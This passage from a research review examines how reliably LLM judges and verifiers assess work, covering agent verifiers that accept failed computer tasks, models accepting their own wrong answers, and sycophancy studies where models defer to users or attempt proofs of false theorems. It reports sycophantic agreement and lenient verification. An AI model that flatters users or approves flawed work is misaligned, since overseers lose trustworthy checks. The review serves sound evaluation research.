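A veto rule, which rejected a comment if at least four of the 14 judges called it invalid, performed better. Its largest error was 2.8 points, although the researchers used the human labels to choose the threshold of four. The veto accepted 95.5% of valid comments but also 69.1% of invalid ones. Its estimates were good mainly because its wrong rejections and wrong acceptances roughly cancelled out. When 92.5% of comments are valid, it wrongly rejects about 4% of all comments and wrongly accepts about 5%. If only half were valid, it would accept 82% and overestimate the share of valid comments by 32 points.

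A stricter veto would soon reject too many valid comments. If one judge were enough to reject a comment, the method would catch about three quarters of the invalid comments but could lose up to 42% of the valid ones, since all 14 judges agreed on only 58% of those.

### Fitting the judges' error rates

The third remedy is a regression that estimates the judges' error rates and corrects for them. It uses the same formula for the accepted share as the Rogan–Gladen correction. Each pairing of one of the 14 judges with one of the 14 models that wrote comments gives one accepted share, for a total of 196. The regression uses these to estimate 42 unknowns: each writer's quality, and each judge's true acceptance and correct rejection rates.

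The accepted shares can't determine these values alone, because raising every writer's estimated quality and adjusting the judges' rates can fit the shares equally well. Jain and colleagues therefore penalised estimates that differed from the human labels, giving the most weight to the correct rejection rate. Without human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. Labels for one writer made the regression about as accurate as the best vote, and with labels for five writers, the error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points.

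That last test was fairly easy, because five of the six writers were between 92.8% and 95.4% according to the human labels. Predicting that a writer will match the average of the other five, without using any judge, gives an average error of 2.3 points. The regression roughly halves this error, a smaller improvement than the comparison with the votes suggests.

The regression assumes that each judge's error rates are the same whichever model wrote the work. This fails if one model's errors are harder to spot than another's. Suppose the regression has estimated that a judge accepts 96% of correct work and 75% of wrong work, but the judge accepts 85% of a new model's wrong work because its errors are subtler. If half of the new model's work is correct, the corrected estimate will be 74%.

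*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows how much a judge's acceptance rates can vary with the model that wrote the answers. Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The gap between how often it accepted correct answers and how often it accepted wrong ones was 9 points for Gemma and 38 points for Qwen. On mathematics questions the gaps were closer, at 40 and 52 points. In one of the biology comparisons, applying the same error rates to both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

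### Judging what agents have done

A verifier judging an agent often has to work out from a series of screenshots and actions whether the agent completed its task. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Let's Think in Two Steps* with models that read images as well as text. The agents had made about 1,300 attempts at tasks on websites and desktop computers, such as buying the cheapest product of a certain kind. They succeeded in 47% of the web tasks and 22% of the desktop tasks.

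Scripts that could read the state of the website or computer determined whether each attempt had succeeded. The researchers first repaired many faulty scripts for the web tasks, and the repaired versions matched human labels on 98% of a separate set of attempts. The verifiers could reply "success", "partial success" or "failure", and "partial success" counted as a rejection.

The table shows results for six of the 14 models, with the ordinary prompt and with the researchers' two-step method. All figures are percentages.

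| Verifier | Successes accepted, ordinary prompt | Failures rejected, ordinary prompt | Successes accepted, two steps | Failures rejected, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96 | 34 | 90 | 51 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96 | 40 | 92 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 55 | 88 | 76 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 64 | 87 | 78 |
| o4-mini | 88 | 71 | 86 | 82 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 78 | 85 | 87 |

The paper says failure detection (the share of failed attempts that a verifier rejects) was as low as 50%, but four of the 14 models scored below 50% with the ordinary prompt. Stronger models generally did better, though GPT-5 still accepted 22% of the failed attempts.

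Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies remained concentrated at the favourable end in all the reply templates tested. There were at least 28, including scores from 1 to 10, lists of true/false statements, and reordered or reworded criteria. The bias was larger when the model could answer only "success" or "failure" than when it could also call an attempt a partial success, which let it reject the attempt without calling it a failure. Removing this third option lowered failure detection from 47% to 36% on the web tasks and from 63% to 61% on the desktop tasks.

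A majority vote over eight verdicts from the same model hardly changed how well the model detected failures on the web tasks, since it usually repeated its mistake. Giving it a web search tool didn't help either.

Andrade and colleagues also found that a verifier's error rates depend on which agent it is judging, contrary to the regression's assumption. Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 42% of the failed attempts at web tasks by an agent built on GPT-4o, but only 28% of those by a stronger agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

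### Describing success before seeing the work

In the two-step method, the model first gets only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes how people usually complete such tasks. It then gets this description and the agent's full attempt, and judges the attempt. For example, if the task is to buy the cheapest phone case, the description might mention sorting the results by price. The model can then detect that the agent bought the first result without sorting.

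GPT-4.1 mini improved the most, with failure detection rising by 25 points and accuracy by 14. GPT-5 gained 9 points in failure detection and 5 in accuracy. Most of the models accepted slightly fewer successful attempts with this method.

The benefit depends on whether the model describes success before it sees the agent's attempt. When Gemini 2.5 Flash saw the attempt first and wrote its description and verdict in one reply, failure detection on the web tasks rose only from 47% to 49%. When it wrote the description before seeing the attempt, failure detection reached 67% with nearly the same prompts and 71% with prompts designed for the method. This is probably because a model that has already seen the attempt tends to describe success in a way that fits what the agent did.

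The gain could come from a stricter criterion, better sensitivity, or both. Another experiment by Andrade and colleagues allows a comparison. They sampled eight verdicts for each web attempt, calculated the share that were "success", and used 605 labelled attempts to choose the minimum share for accepting an attempt. They then tested this threshold on the remaining 305. The last column below is calculated from the published rates.

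| Method on 305 web attempts | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary verdict | 92% | 41% | 1.18 |
| Eight verdicts with an adjusted threshold | 77% | 68% | 1.21 |
| Two-step method | 84% | 71% | 1.55 |

The adjusted threshold made the verifier much stricter but barely changed its sensitivity, as signal detection theory predicts. Accuracy rose from 65% to 72%, so the model had useful evidence that wasn't reflected in its ordinary verdicts. The two-step method raised accuracy to 76% without needing labelled attempts, and it appears to have improved sensitivity as well. With 305 attempts, some of this difference could be chance, but sensitivity calculated the same way also rises for GPT-5 in the larger test, from about 1.85 to 2.16.

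Better verdicts also helped agents when the verifier gave feedback during the task. On the web tasks, an agent succeeded 45% of the time alone, 46% with an ordinary verifier and 54% with a two-step verifier. On the desktop tasks, the rates were 22%, 24% and 27%. In a simulated robot task, assembling a stand and hanging a tool on it, the agent succeeded 24% of the time alone, 16% with the ordinary verifier and 32% with the two-step verifier. The robot results come from only 50 attempts per condition, so the drop from 24% to 16% is a difference of four attempts.

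The two-step verifier still missed some failures because it misread the screenshots. In one case, both the agent and the verifier miscounted the objects in a picture. Describing success in advance doesn't help with this kind of error.

### Results from 2026

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, reached a similar conclusion about the order of the steps. Their verifier writes its success criteria from the task alone, because a model that writes and applies the criteria in one step tends to fit them to the agent's behaviour. It also selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. Two older verifiers had false acceptance rates of at least 45% and at least 22%. The new one, which uses GPT-5.2, had a rate between 1% and 8%. Some of the improvement may come from the newer model, since the older verifiers used GPT-4o and o4-mini.

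Low false acceptance rates are also possible in medicine. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested whether judges could detect faults that researchers had inserted into records of clinical work. The best judges, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, scored 0.81 for discrimination, and six judges combined scored about 0.85. If 1% of cases contained a fault, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct; if 5% did, 63% would be. These numbers fit a judge that catches about 84% of faults and gives a false alarm in about 2.5% of sound cases.

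Two judges with nearly the same accuracy can make different kinds of mistake. In a classification task in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GLM-5.3 was right 96.7% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5, at its default setting, 96.5%. The paper also reports a "leniency" figure for each judge, which the published error counts suggest is the share of its mistakes that were too lenient. This was 86.8% for GLM-5.3 and 54.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding long examples to the prompt lowered leniency from 81.3% to 52.4% across the models but left accuracy almost unchanged. GLM-5.3 was right only 62.3% of the time on ambiguous items, so the high accuracy depended on easy ones.

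Some judges make the opposite mistake and report violations that didn't happen. In *PROBE* (2026), a model judged whether agents had broken a policy, and humans checked 207 of its verdicts. The model missed four of the 42 violations but wrongly reported violations in 121 of the other 165 cases. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests how well models respect human rights, found that ChatGPT raised false alarms more often than it missed violations, while Grok, Gemini and the Arabic-focused model Fanar did the reverse.

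Error rates vary in mathematics too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a set of 500 problems. It also cites AceMath-7B-RM, a model built to score mathematical answers, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Those wrong answers may have been easy to reject because researchers had made them by corrupting other answers.

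### When the evidence itself is misleading

A verifier can also accept a wrong answer because the evidence it sees supports that answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model and its judge agreeing because both rely on the same outdated source.

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) tested this with a research assistant for a historical archive of 17,807 documents. The assistant searches the archive with software tools and sees only the text they return. One tool could return at most 20 documents, so its output for the year 1920 was "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 matched. Neither the assistant nor a verifier reading the same text could tell that 4,752 were missing.

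Jeffries built 40 cases, ten for each of four kinds of misleading output:

- The tool had searched only part of a text but reported a full search.
- The tool had cut off a list of results without mentioning it.
- The tool had estimated a page number but presented it as exact.
- The tool gave a document's number without explaining that page scans have a separate numbering system.

For each case, he wrote one false answer based on the misleading output. Three verifiers judged whether the tool's output supported the answer, once with the original wording and once with wording that included the missing information. The verifiers came from the same three model families as the agents in the study, which were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

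For the first three kinds, the verifiers accepted the false answer 90 times out of 90 with the misleading wording and never with the clear wording. The answer was the same under both wordings, so the tool's wording caused the change. The clear wording sometimes also included instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent from a document, so the added facts may not explain the whole effect.

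In the numbering cases, acceptances fell only from 18 to 14 out of 30, even though the clear wording labelled the number as a document number. The verifiers had the relevant information but often failed to use it.

A further experiment used 46 false answers that agents had written after reading misleading output about the extent of a search or the number of results. Two verifiers judged each answer under four conditions. The table shows how often they accepted the answers.

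| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Asking the verifiers about correctness made no difference when they lacked the facts. When they had the facts but were not asked about correctness, they still often called false answers "supported", perhaps because they were judging them only against the tool's output. The same models rejected every one of these false answers when they had the facts and were asked about correctness, so a general bias towards agreeing can't explain the acceptances in the first column.

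This experiment contained no right answers, so a verifier that had started rejecting everything would also score 0% in the last cell. Jeffries chose cases with known faults in a single system, so the results show that a high false acceptance rate can occur without any bias in the verifier, but not how common such faults are.

Missing evidence affects judges in other studies too. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of checking 120 computer tasks. A program that read the exact state of the software agreed with human verdicts on 113 tasks. A model judge agreed on 95, and in some applications it saw only part of what had happened. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), access to the source text raised all three judges' F1 scores from about 0.2 to between 0.34 and 0.48. F1 combines the share of errors a judge finds with the share of its warnings that are correct.

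### Why the cause is hard to identify

A model that accepts most correct answers but rejects few wrong ones may be biased towards agreeing, unable to find the flaws, or applying lenient standards. Its acceptance and rejection rates can't distinguish between these causes.

Reversing the question would help test for acquiescence, but Jain and colleagues asked it in only one direction. The judges that over-reported violations were asked about faults, which may have encouraged them to find some, but those studies also used different tasks and models. The templates that Andrade and colleagues tried make it unlikely that a preference for one label or position explains their results, but a verifier could still be inclined to approve the agent's work however the question is asked.

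A researcher can test whether a model is unable to spot a flaw by pointing it out and seeing whether the verdict changes. Jeffries nearly did this by supplying the missing facts. Results from the two-step method are harder to interpret, because a description of success may show the model what to look for, set a stricter standard, or make the agent's own choices less persuasive.

The reference labels can also be too lenient or too strict. Some of the benchmark scripts that Andrade and colleagues used accept an agent that buys the first search result without comparing prices, as long as it happens to be the cheapest. The two-step verifier rejected some of these attempts, and the scoring counted this as an error. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two researchers reviewed attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a later version of the desktop tasks, had marked as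 failures. They agreed that 34 had succeeded, including one in which the agent had completed the task with typed commands instead of the graphical interface. The benchmark would count a verifier's correct acceptance of such an attempt as a false acceptance.

To separate the causes, an experiment would have to reverse the question, point out the flaw and state the standard, each independently and on the same work, and none of these studies did all three.

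## Whether it matters who proposed the answer

A verifier may judge its own answer or one from another model or a person. The prompt may also name a source for the answer, which may not be the real one. The actual source and the stated source can both affect the verdict, and testing them requires different experiments.

A tester can measure the effect of stated authorship by changing only the source that the prompt names, as in a test for sycophancy. This doesn't work for actual authorship, because if the prompt names no source, a verifier can't treat the same words differently depending on who wrote them. Actual authorship can matter only because models give different wrong answers, so a tester has to compare how a verifier judges its own wrong answers with how it judges those of other models. The comparison must also allow for some verifiers being more lenient than others, and for some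 models' errors being harder to spot.

### Accepting one's own errors

Jin and colleagues made this comparison with six small open-weight models and five datasets of questions about medical images. Each model first judged only its own answers. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers and gave incorrect verdicts 48.5% of the time, hardly better than a coin flip. The false acceptance rate was higher than the false rejection rate in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

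A model that accepts most of its own errors may simply accept most errors. To check, the researchers had each of the six models judge the wrong answers from all six, which produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 answers. The prompt didn't include the source of an answer. After a statistical adjustment for lenient verifiers and for errors that were hard to spot, every model was still more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors.

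Jin and colleagues use an odds ratio to compare how often a verifier accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts those of other models. Suppose a verifier accepts 80 out of 100 of its own wrong answers and 50 out of 100 from other models. The odds of acceptance are 80 to 20, or 4, for its own answers and 50 to 50, or 1, for the others. The odds ratio is therefore 4, although the acceptance rate is only 1.6 times as high. The adjusted odds ratios in the study ranged from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma-1.5-4B. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% and 90% of its own, respectively.

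The models might favour their own answers whether or not the answers are right. In a further test with 1,200 answers, half of them right, the models on average accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers. The preference therefore seemed stronger for errors, by 7.1 points, but much of this gap comes from Gemma 4, whose gap was 26 points. The average gap for the other five models was 3.3 points, and no model's gap was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The evidence that models favour their own answers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they especially favour their own errors.

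We should expect some preference of this kind even when a model doesn't know that an answer is its own, because a model tends to give the answer it finds most plausible and will probably still find it plausible when judging it. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) supports this explanation. When Gemma 3 27B judged wrong answers that it had not produced, its ability to detect them depended on how plausible they were. A model might also favour answers written in its own style, a possibility that Jin and colleagues didn't rule out.

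### Looking for the cause

Hiding the proposed answer removes its influence on the verifier, but the same model still tends to misread the image in the same way. As the first section described, when Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and asked the same model again, it gave an identical or compatible answer in 79.0% of cases (75.7% by a more detailed count in the paper's appendix). Only 8.3% of the new answers were right.

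Testing a proposed answer against the model's own new answer can make verification worse. When the researchers accepted a proposed answer if it agreed with the new one, the average false acceptance rate rose from 71% to about 90%.

Another possibility is that the verifier relies too little on the image. When Jin and colleagues replaced each image with the most similar one available, the verifier still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers and 70.4% of the right answers that it had originally accepted. Some replacements may have shown the same medical finding, so this doesn't prove that the models ignored the image. Marking the relevant part of the original image, or cropping the image to it, didn't reliably help the models tell right answers from wrong ones.

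Giving the models a fact that settled the question did help. The questions asked whether a region's centre was in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. Without extra information, five models gave a correct verdict in 48.25% of attempts. This rose to 57.25% when the prompt included the coordinate needed to answer, but fell to 44.25% when it included the other coordinate, which was accurate but irrelevant. Even with the decisive fact, the models' clear verdicts were correct only about 60% of the time, so a lack of evidence was not their only problem.

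### Testing one distinguishing fact

Jin and colleagues based a remedy on this result, which they call MirageCheck. It rechecks only the answers that the verifier has accepted. Suppose that the verifier has accepted "left lung" as the location of a mass:

1. The model answers the original question again without seeing the proposed answer. This time it says "right lung".
2. It sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would distinguish them, such as "On which side of the chest is the mass?"
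3. In a new conversation, it sees the image and the neutral question but neither answer, and records what it observes.
4. In another conversation, it sees this record and the two answers in random order, without knowing which one was the proposed answer. It chooses the answer that the record supports, and the acceptance stands only if this is the proposed answer.

The fresh answer only shows what to look for and doesn't count as a vote against the proposed answer. But the method depends on the two answers differing, so it will probably miss errors that the model repeats exactly.

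MirageCheck lowered the average false acceptance rate to 44.8%. This is 14.6 points below the strongest alternative, the two-step method of Andrade and colleagues, and 26 points below ordinary verification. (The paper's main results table implies a difference of 19.4 points from the two-step method, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.)

MirageCheck also revokes many correct acceptances. In the published averages, the true acceptance rate fell from about 81% with ordinary verification to 64%, so balanced accuracy rose only from 55.2% to 59.8%. The method also needs about nine requests to the model for each answer.

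Some of the improvement may come from stricter verdicts. The researchers tested this on one dataset, PMC-VQA, by revoking acceptances at random, which lowered balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 55.3%. This is a weak test, because a stricter verifier would revoke its least certain acceptances first. A stronger test uses signal detection theory, which predicts that the ordinary verifier would reach about 58.9% with a neutral criterion. MirageCheck reached 64.2%, so it also seems to have improved sensitivity on this dataset. On MedXpert-QA, the false acceptance rate fell from 76% to 42%, but balanced accuracy stayed at about 52%, so sensitivity did not improve.

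### Feeding the verdicts back to the model

False acceptances left most wrong answers uncorrected in Jin and colleagues' five-round loop, where the model received a verdict on each answer before trying again. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong and accepted, while only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up right. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% on the first answers to 38.6% after the loop.

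With MirageCheck in the same loop, the share of initially wrong answers that the verifier accepted at least once fell from 87.7% to 42.7%. But final accuracy was 41.3%, almost the same as at the start. Better verdicts kept the loop from lowering accuracy on average, but they didn't make the models much better at finding the right answer, which suggests that false acceptances were not the main reason errors persisted. MedGemma, which had the strongest preference for its own errors, accepted more wrong answers with MirageCheck than without it on three of the five datasets.

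### The same claim under a different name

In these experiments, the verifier didn't know whose answer it was judging. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested the effect of stated authorship by placing the same false claim in different parts of a conversation. While a model was working on a problem, they inserted an error into its reasoning, such as "5 × 16 = 96", and then asked it to check that reasoning for mistakes. In some versions, the claim also appeared word for word in a message from the user, in a tool's output or in a block of stored notes labelled "memory".

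The table shows how often the models explicitly identified the claim as wrong, for six of the 12 combinations of model and task. All figures are percentages, from about 30 problems per row.

| Model and task | Only in its own reasoning | Also from the user | Also from a tool | Also in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0 | 93 | 27 | 77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0 | 60 | 3 | 87 |
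| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17 | 43 | 43 | 70 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40 | 90 | 87 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 77 | 93 | 80 | 93 |

At least one outside source significantly increased corrections in 10 of the 12 combinations. Repetition alone doesn't explain this, since repeating the claim within the model's own reasoning raised corrections by only 6.7 points in a control experiment. However, Chen and colleagues used only problems on which the model had failed to correct the error without being asked, so the gains would probably be smaller on ordinary problems. Final answers also changed little, because the models often worked out the right value without mentioning the earlier mistake. The experiment is therefore better evidence of when a model points out an error than of whether it can find one.

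These models contradicted the user more readily than themselves, the opposite of what we would expect from sycophancy. But they were prompted to look for mistakes, and the user's message contained only the claim, without any sign that the user believed it. Instructions can easily reverse the result. Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim from memory in 3.3% of cases by default, but in 70% when it was instructed to treat the memory as true and not verify it.

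The name attached to a piece of work doesn't always matter. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used two models to generate nearly 10,000 reviews and found that the author's stated identity had minimal effect on the scores. A one-sentence instruction to verify the work, however, roughly doubled the share of planted errors that the models found.

### Requests to prove false theorems

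In *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev tested sycophancy by asking models to prove 504 false mathematical statements. They used a model to alter problems from 2025 competitions, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked the results. For example, a question asking for the difference between two areas became a request to show that the difference was 40, which was wrong.

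Another model classified the responses, and its labels matched human labels on 95% of a sample. A response counted as sycophantic if it tried to prove the statement without noticing that it was false. Among ten models, the share of sycophantic responses ranged from 29.0% for GPT-5 to 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

These figures don't isolate deference to the user, because the researchers never presented the same statements neutrally. Some models may have missed the error because the mathematics was too hard. On the proof problems, GPT-5 tried to prove 47.7% of the false statements whose original problems it had failed to solve, but only 21.5% of those whose original problems it had solved. Asking a model to prove a statement also implies that the statement is true, and doesn't require the model to judge whether it is. Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the problem before solving it lowered its rate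 by 34.1 percentage points.

Petrov and colleagues also made a false theorem look like the model's own. They asked the model to invent a theorem, replaced its reply with one of the false statements, and then asked for a proof. The sycophancy rate rose by up to 15.6 points. If models had accepted the false statements mainly because they came from the user, the rate should have fallen. As in Chen and colleagues' experiment, models seem less inclined to challenge a claim that appears to be their own. Still, the user asked for a proof in both versions, so some of the pressure to agree remained.

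A test with only false statements also gives a perfect score to a model that rejects everything. Petrov and colleagues measured performance on the original problems separately, which would reveal such a model. *Euston* (2026) addresses this more directly by having models judge matched pairs of true and false statements.

### Answers attributed to the user

A model that agrees with a user isn't necessarily being sycophantic, since it might have given the same answer anyway. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) therefore compares the model's answers to each question with and without the user's stated belief, and counts only the changes that the belief causes.

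According to *SWAY* (2026), Sharma and colleagues ran some of the first controlled experiments of this kind in 2023. They also found a possible cause in training. People tended to give higher ratings to responses that agreed with the user, and so did models trained to predict such ratings. Training a model to earn high ratings can therefore reward it for agreeing.

Later studies confirmed that a user's opinion can have a large effect. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. The rate differed by no more than 4.4 points for any model depending on whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert. But comparing answers with and without a user's opinion doesn't show whether it matters that the opinion came from the user, because the model might have followed the same claim from anyone.

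Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, separated the effect of a claim from the effect of who made it. They tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) on multiple-choice exam questions that the model had already answered correctly. They then added a sentence supporting one wrong option and varied its source. The sentence might be "I believe the answer is C", "I asked someone else, and they said the answer was C" or "A domain expert says the answer is C".

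The models followed the wrong suggestion more often when it came from the user than when it came from an unnamed other person, and much more often still when it came from an expert, textbook or lookup tool. When the user and an expert or similar source suggested different wrong options, models that changed their answer chose the source's option more often than the user's. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy.

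These models were therefore responding mainly to the claim and how reliable it seemed, with some added deference to the user. A preference for the word "yes" can't explain the results, because the models replied with the letter of an option. A general tendency to agree with any statement might explain part of the results, but the experiment can't measure how much. Every suggestion had a source, whereas most true/false tests present the proposed answer without one.

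Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the models were trying to please the user. One version of the prompt said that the user would see the answer, and the other said that only an independent grader would. The user's wrong belief had about the same effect in both, and separate checks showed that the models understood who would see the answer. This is evidence against a deliberate attempt to win approval, but the models could still have learned a habit of agreeing from users' ratings, which could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

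Some evidence suggests that a social habit contributes to the bias towards agreeing. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models before and after training that made their replies warmer. The warm models' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher on ordinary questions and 11 points higher when the user stated a wrong belief. The difference of about 4 points suggests that warmth made the models more likely to agree with the user, as well as less accurate in general.

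If much of sycophancy is a readiness to accept claims, reducing it may also make a model ignore good advice. Shapira and colleagues tested this by adding questions that the model had initially got wrong and suggesting the correct answer, so that half of all suggestions were right. Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of those from sources described as reliable, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Instructions not to defer to the user lowered the adoption rate for both the user and these sources.

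On this set of questions, a model that adopted every suggestion and one that kept all its original answers would both be right half the time. A tester therefore can't assess a model's judgment from how often it agrees with the user without looking at right and wrong suggestions separately. The same applies to true/false verification. If naming the user as the source makes the verifier accept both right and wrong answers more often, it may have changed only the verifier's criterion, not its sensitivity.

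## How an "unable to determine" option changes the scoring

"Unable to determine" is a correct verdict when the evidence doesn't settle the question, but an abstention when the evidence does settle it and the model can't work out the answer.

### Two meanings of the third verdict

Suppose a cook shares 3 dozen eggs equally among some children, and a tester asks whether each child receives 9. The correct answer is "unable to determine" because the problem doesn't give the number of children, so both "right" and "wrong" are mistakes. If the tester instead asks whether Adam Kalai, the first author of "Why Language Models Hallucinate", was born on 15 June, a date DeepSeek-V3 gave, the correct verdict is "wrong", because the paper says his birthday is in autumn. A model that replies "unable to determine" to this second question avoids a mistake but doesn't answer it.

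*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* classifies statements as true, false or neither for a given model. A statement is true for the model if its probability, given the model's knowledge, reaches a threshold, and false if the probability of its negation reaches a threshold. Otherwise, it is neither. For example, if both thresholds are 80% and the model assigns 60% to a statement and 40% to its negation, the statement is neither true nor false for that model.

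The paper's dataset on cities has items of each kind:

- True: Mâcon is in France.
- False: Dharān is in Ecuador.
- Neither: Staakess is in Marbate.

Staakess and Marbate don't exist. The researchers generated such names from the letter patterns of real ones, then removed any they found in a geographical database or with a web search. No model is likely to have learned anything about them, so "neither" should be the correct answer for every model. However, a model could reasonably call the statement false because there is no such city, so a tester who accepts only "neither" needs to say so in the prompt.

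By the same definition, a statement with a definite answer can also belong to the third class. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but it is neither true nor false for a model that has never come across Bissau. On a test graded by the facts, that model's "unable to determine" would be an abstention.

A model's uncertainty between "true" and "false" isn't a reliable sign that a statement is "neither". The researchers trained classifiers on models' internal activity for true and false statements only, and counted a statement as "neither" when the classifier didn't clearly favour either label. These classifiers often confidently labelled the invented statements true or false. Classifiers trained on examples of all three classes did much better.

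A test that includes both kinds of item should therefore offer separate replies, such as "the information doesn't settle this" and "I don't know". Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether a model that correctly chose "unable to determine" had identified a gap in the evidence or just lacked the knowledge to answer.

### Coverage and penalties

If every item has a definite answer, each "unable to determine" is an abstention. For a test with N items, let C be the number of correct verdicts, W the number of wrong ones and A the number of abstentions, so that C + W + A = N. The tester can then calculate:

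- accuracy over all items = C ÷ N
- accuracy over decided items = C ÷ (C + W)
- coverage = (C + W) ÷ N
- penalty score = C − k × W

The penalty score gives 1 point for a correct verdict, 0 for an abstention and −k for a wrong verdict. The tester chooses k.

Accuracy over all items treats an abstention as an error, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Accuracy over decided items ignores abstentions, so a model that answers one easy question correctly and abstains on the other 99 scores 100%. Multiplying this accuracy by coverage gives accuracy over all items, so readers can calculate either accuracy from the other if the tester also reports coverage. The penalty score combines correct verdicts, errors and abstentions in one number, but it depends on k.

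### When answering is worth the risk

Suppose a model's preferred verdict has a probability p of being correct. It earns 1 point with probability p and loses k points with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is

p − k × (1 − p) = p × (1 + k) − k

An abstention earns 0. Answering is better when the expected score is above 0, which gives the rule

answer only if p > k ÷ (1 + k)

With no penalty, the threshold is 0%, so any answer with a chance of being correct is better than none. The threshold rises to 66.7% when k = 2 and 90% when k = 9.

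The two possible verdicts on a true/false item have probabilities that add up to 100%, so the better guess is always at least 50% likely to be correct. A penalty of k = 1 sets the threshold at 50%, which means abstaining can at best match the expected score of that guess. Abstaining can score higher only if k is greater than 1. On a multiple-choice question with four options, the best guess has at least a 25% chance of being correct, so abstaining can score higher with any penalty above one third.

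The rule depends on p being the real chance of a correct verdict, which is a problem for a verifier that leans towards "yes". Suppose it gives an 80% probability to proposed answers that are right only 55% of the time. With k = 2, it accepts them because 80% is above the threshold, and loses an average of 0.35 points on each.

If abstaining earns o points instead of 0, the threshold becomes (k + o) ÷ (1 + k). The same formula applies when some items are undetermined and the model must use "unable to determine" both for those items and for items it can't judge. If the model assigns a 20% probability to the item being undetermined, that reply has an expected value of 0.2 points. With k = 2, the model should give a verdict only if it assigns that verdict a probability above 73.3%. With three possible labels, the best guess can have a probability below 50%, so a penalty of 1 can be enough to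 make "unable to determine" the better reply.

### A worked case

Suppose a test has 50 right and 50 wrong proposed answers. When a verifier must choose between "right" and "wrong", it gives 70 correct verdicts and makes 30 errors, 25 of them false acceptances. When it can also answer "unable to determine", it gives 55 correct verdicts, makes 15 errors (10 of them false acceptances) and abstains 30 times.

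| Score | Forced verdicts | With the third option |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all items | 70% | 55% |
| Coverage | 100% | 70% |
| Accuracy over decided items | 70% | 78.6% |
| Penalty score, k = 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Penalty score, k = 2 | 10 | 25 |
| Penalty score, k = 3 | −20 | 10 |

Even if the model's knowledge is unchanged, the third option can lower its accuracy over all items, raise its accuracy on decided items, and leave its penalised score the same at k = 1 but higher at k = 2. The model withheld 30 verdicts, of which 15 would have been correct and 15 wrong, so it lost 15 points and avoided 15 × k points in penalties. These amounts are equal at k = 1 because the withheld verdicts were no better than coin flips.

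For the same reason, the result of a comparison between two models can depend entirely on k. The advantage at k = 2 is also less certain than it looks, because on a test of 100 items, a difference of 15 points that comes from 30 changed verdicts has a standard error of about 8.5 points.

### What the abstentions replace

If the model's other verdicts all stayed the same, the 15 errors it avoided in the worked case were false acceptances. The totals don't show whether the 15 correct verdicts it withheld were acceptances of right answers, rejections of wrong ones or a mixture. The table shows the two extremes, with the forced verdicts for comparison.

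| Condition and proposed answer | Verdict: right | Verdict: wrong | Unable to determine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced, answer is right | 45 | 5 | not offered | 50 |
| Forced, answer is wrong | 25 | 25 | not offered | 50 |
| Version A, answer is right | 30 | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| Version A, answer is wrong | 10 | 25 | 15 | 50 |
| Version B, answer is right | 45 | 5 | 0 | 50 |
| Version B, answer is wrong | 10 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

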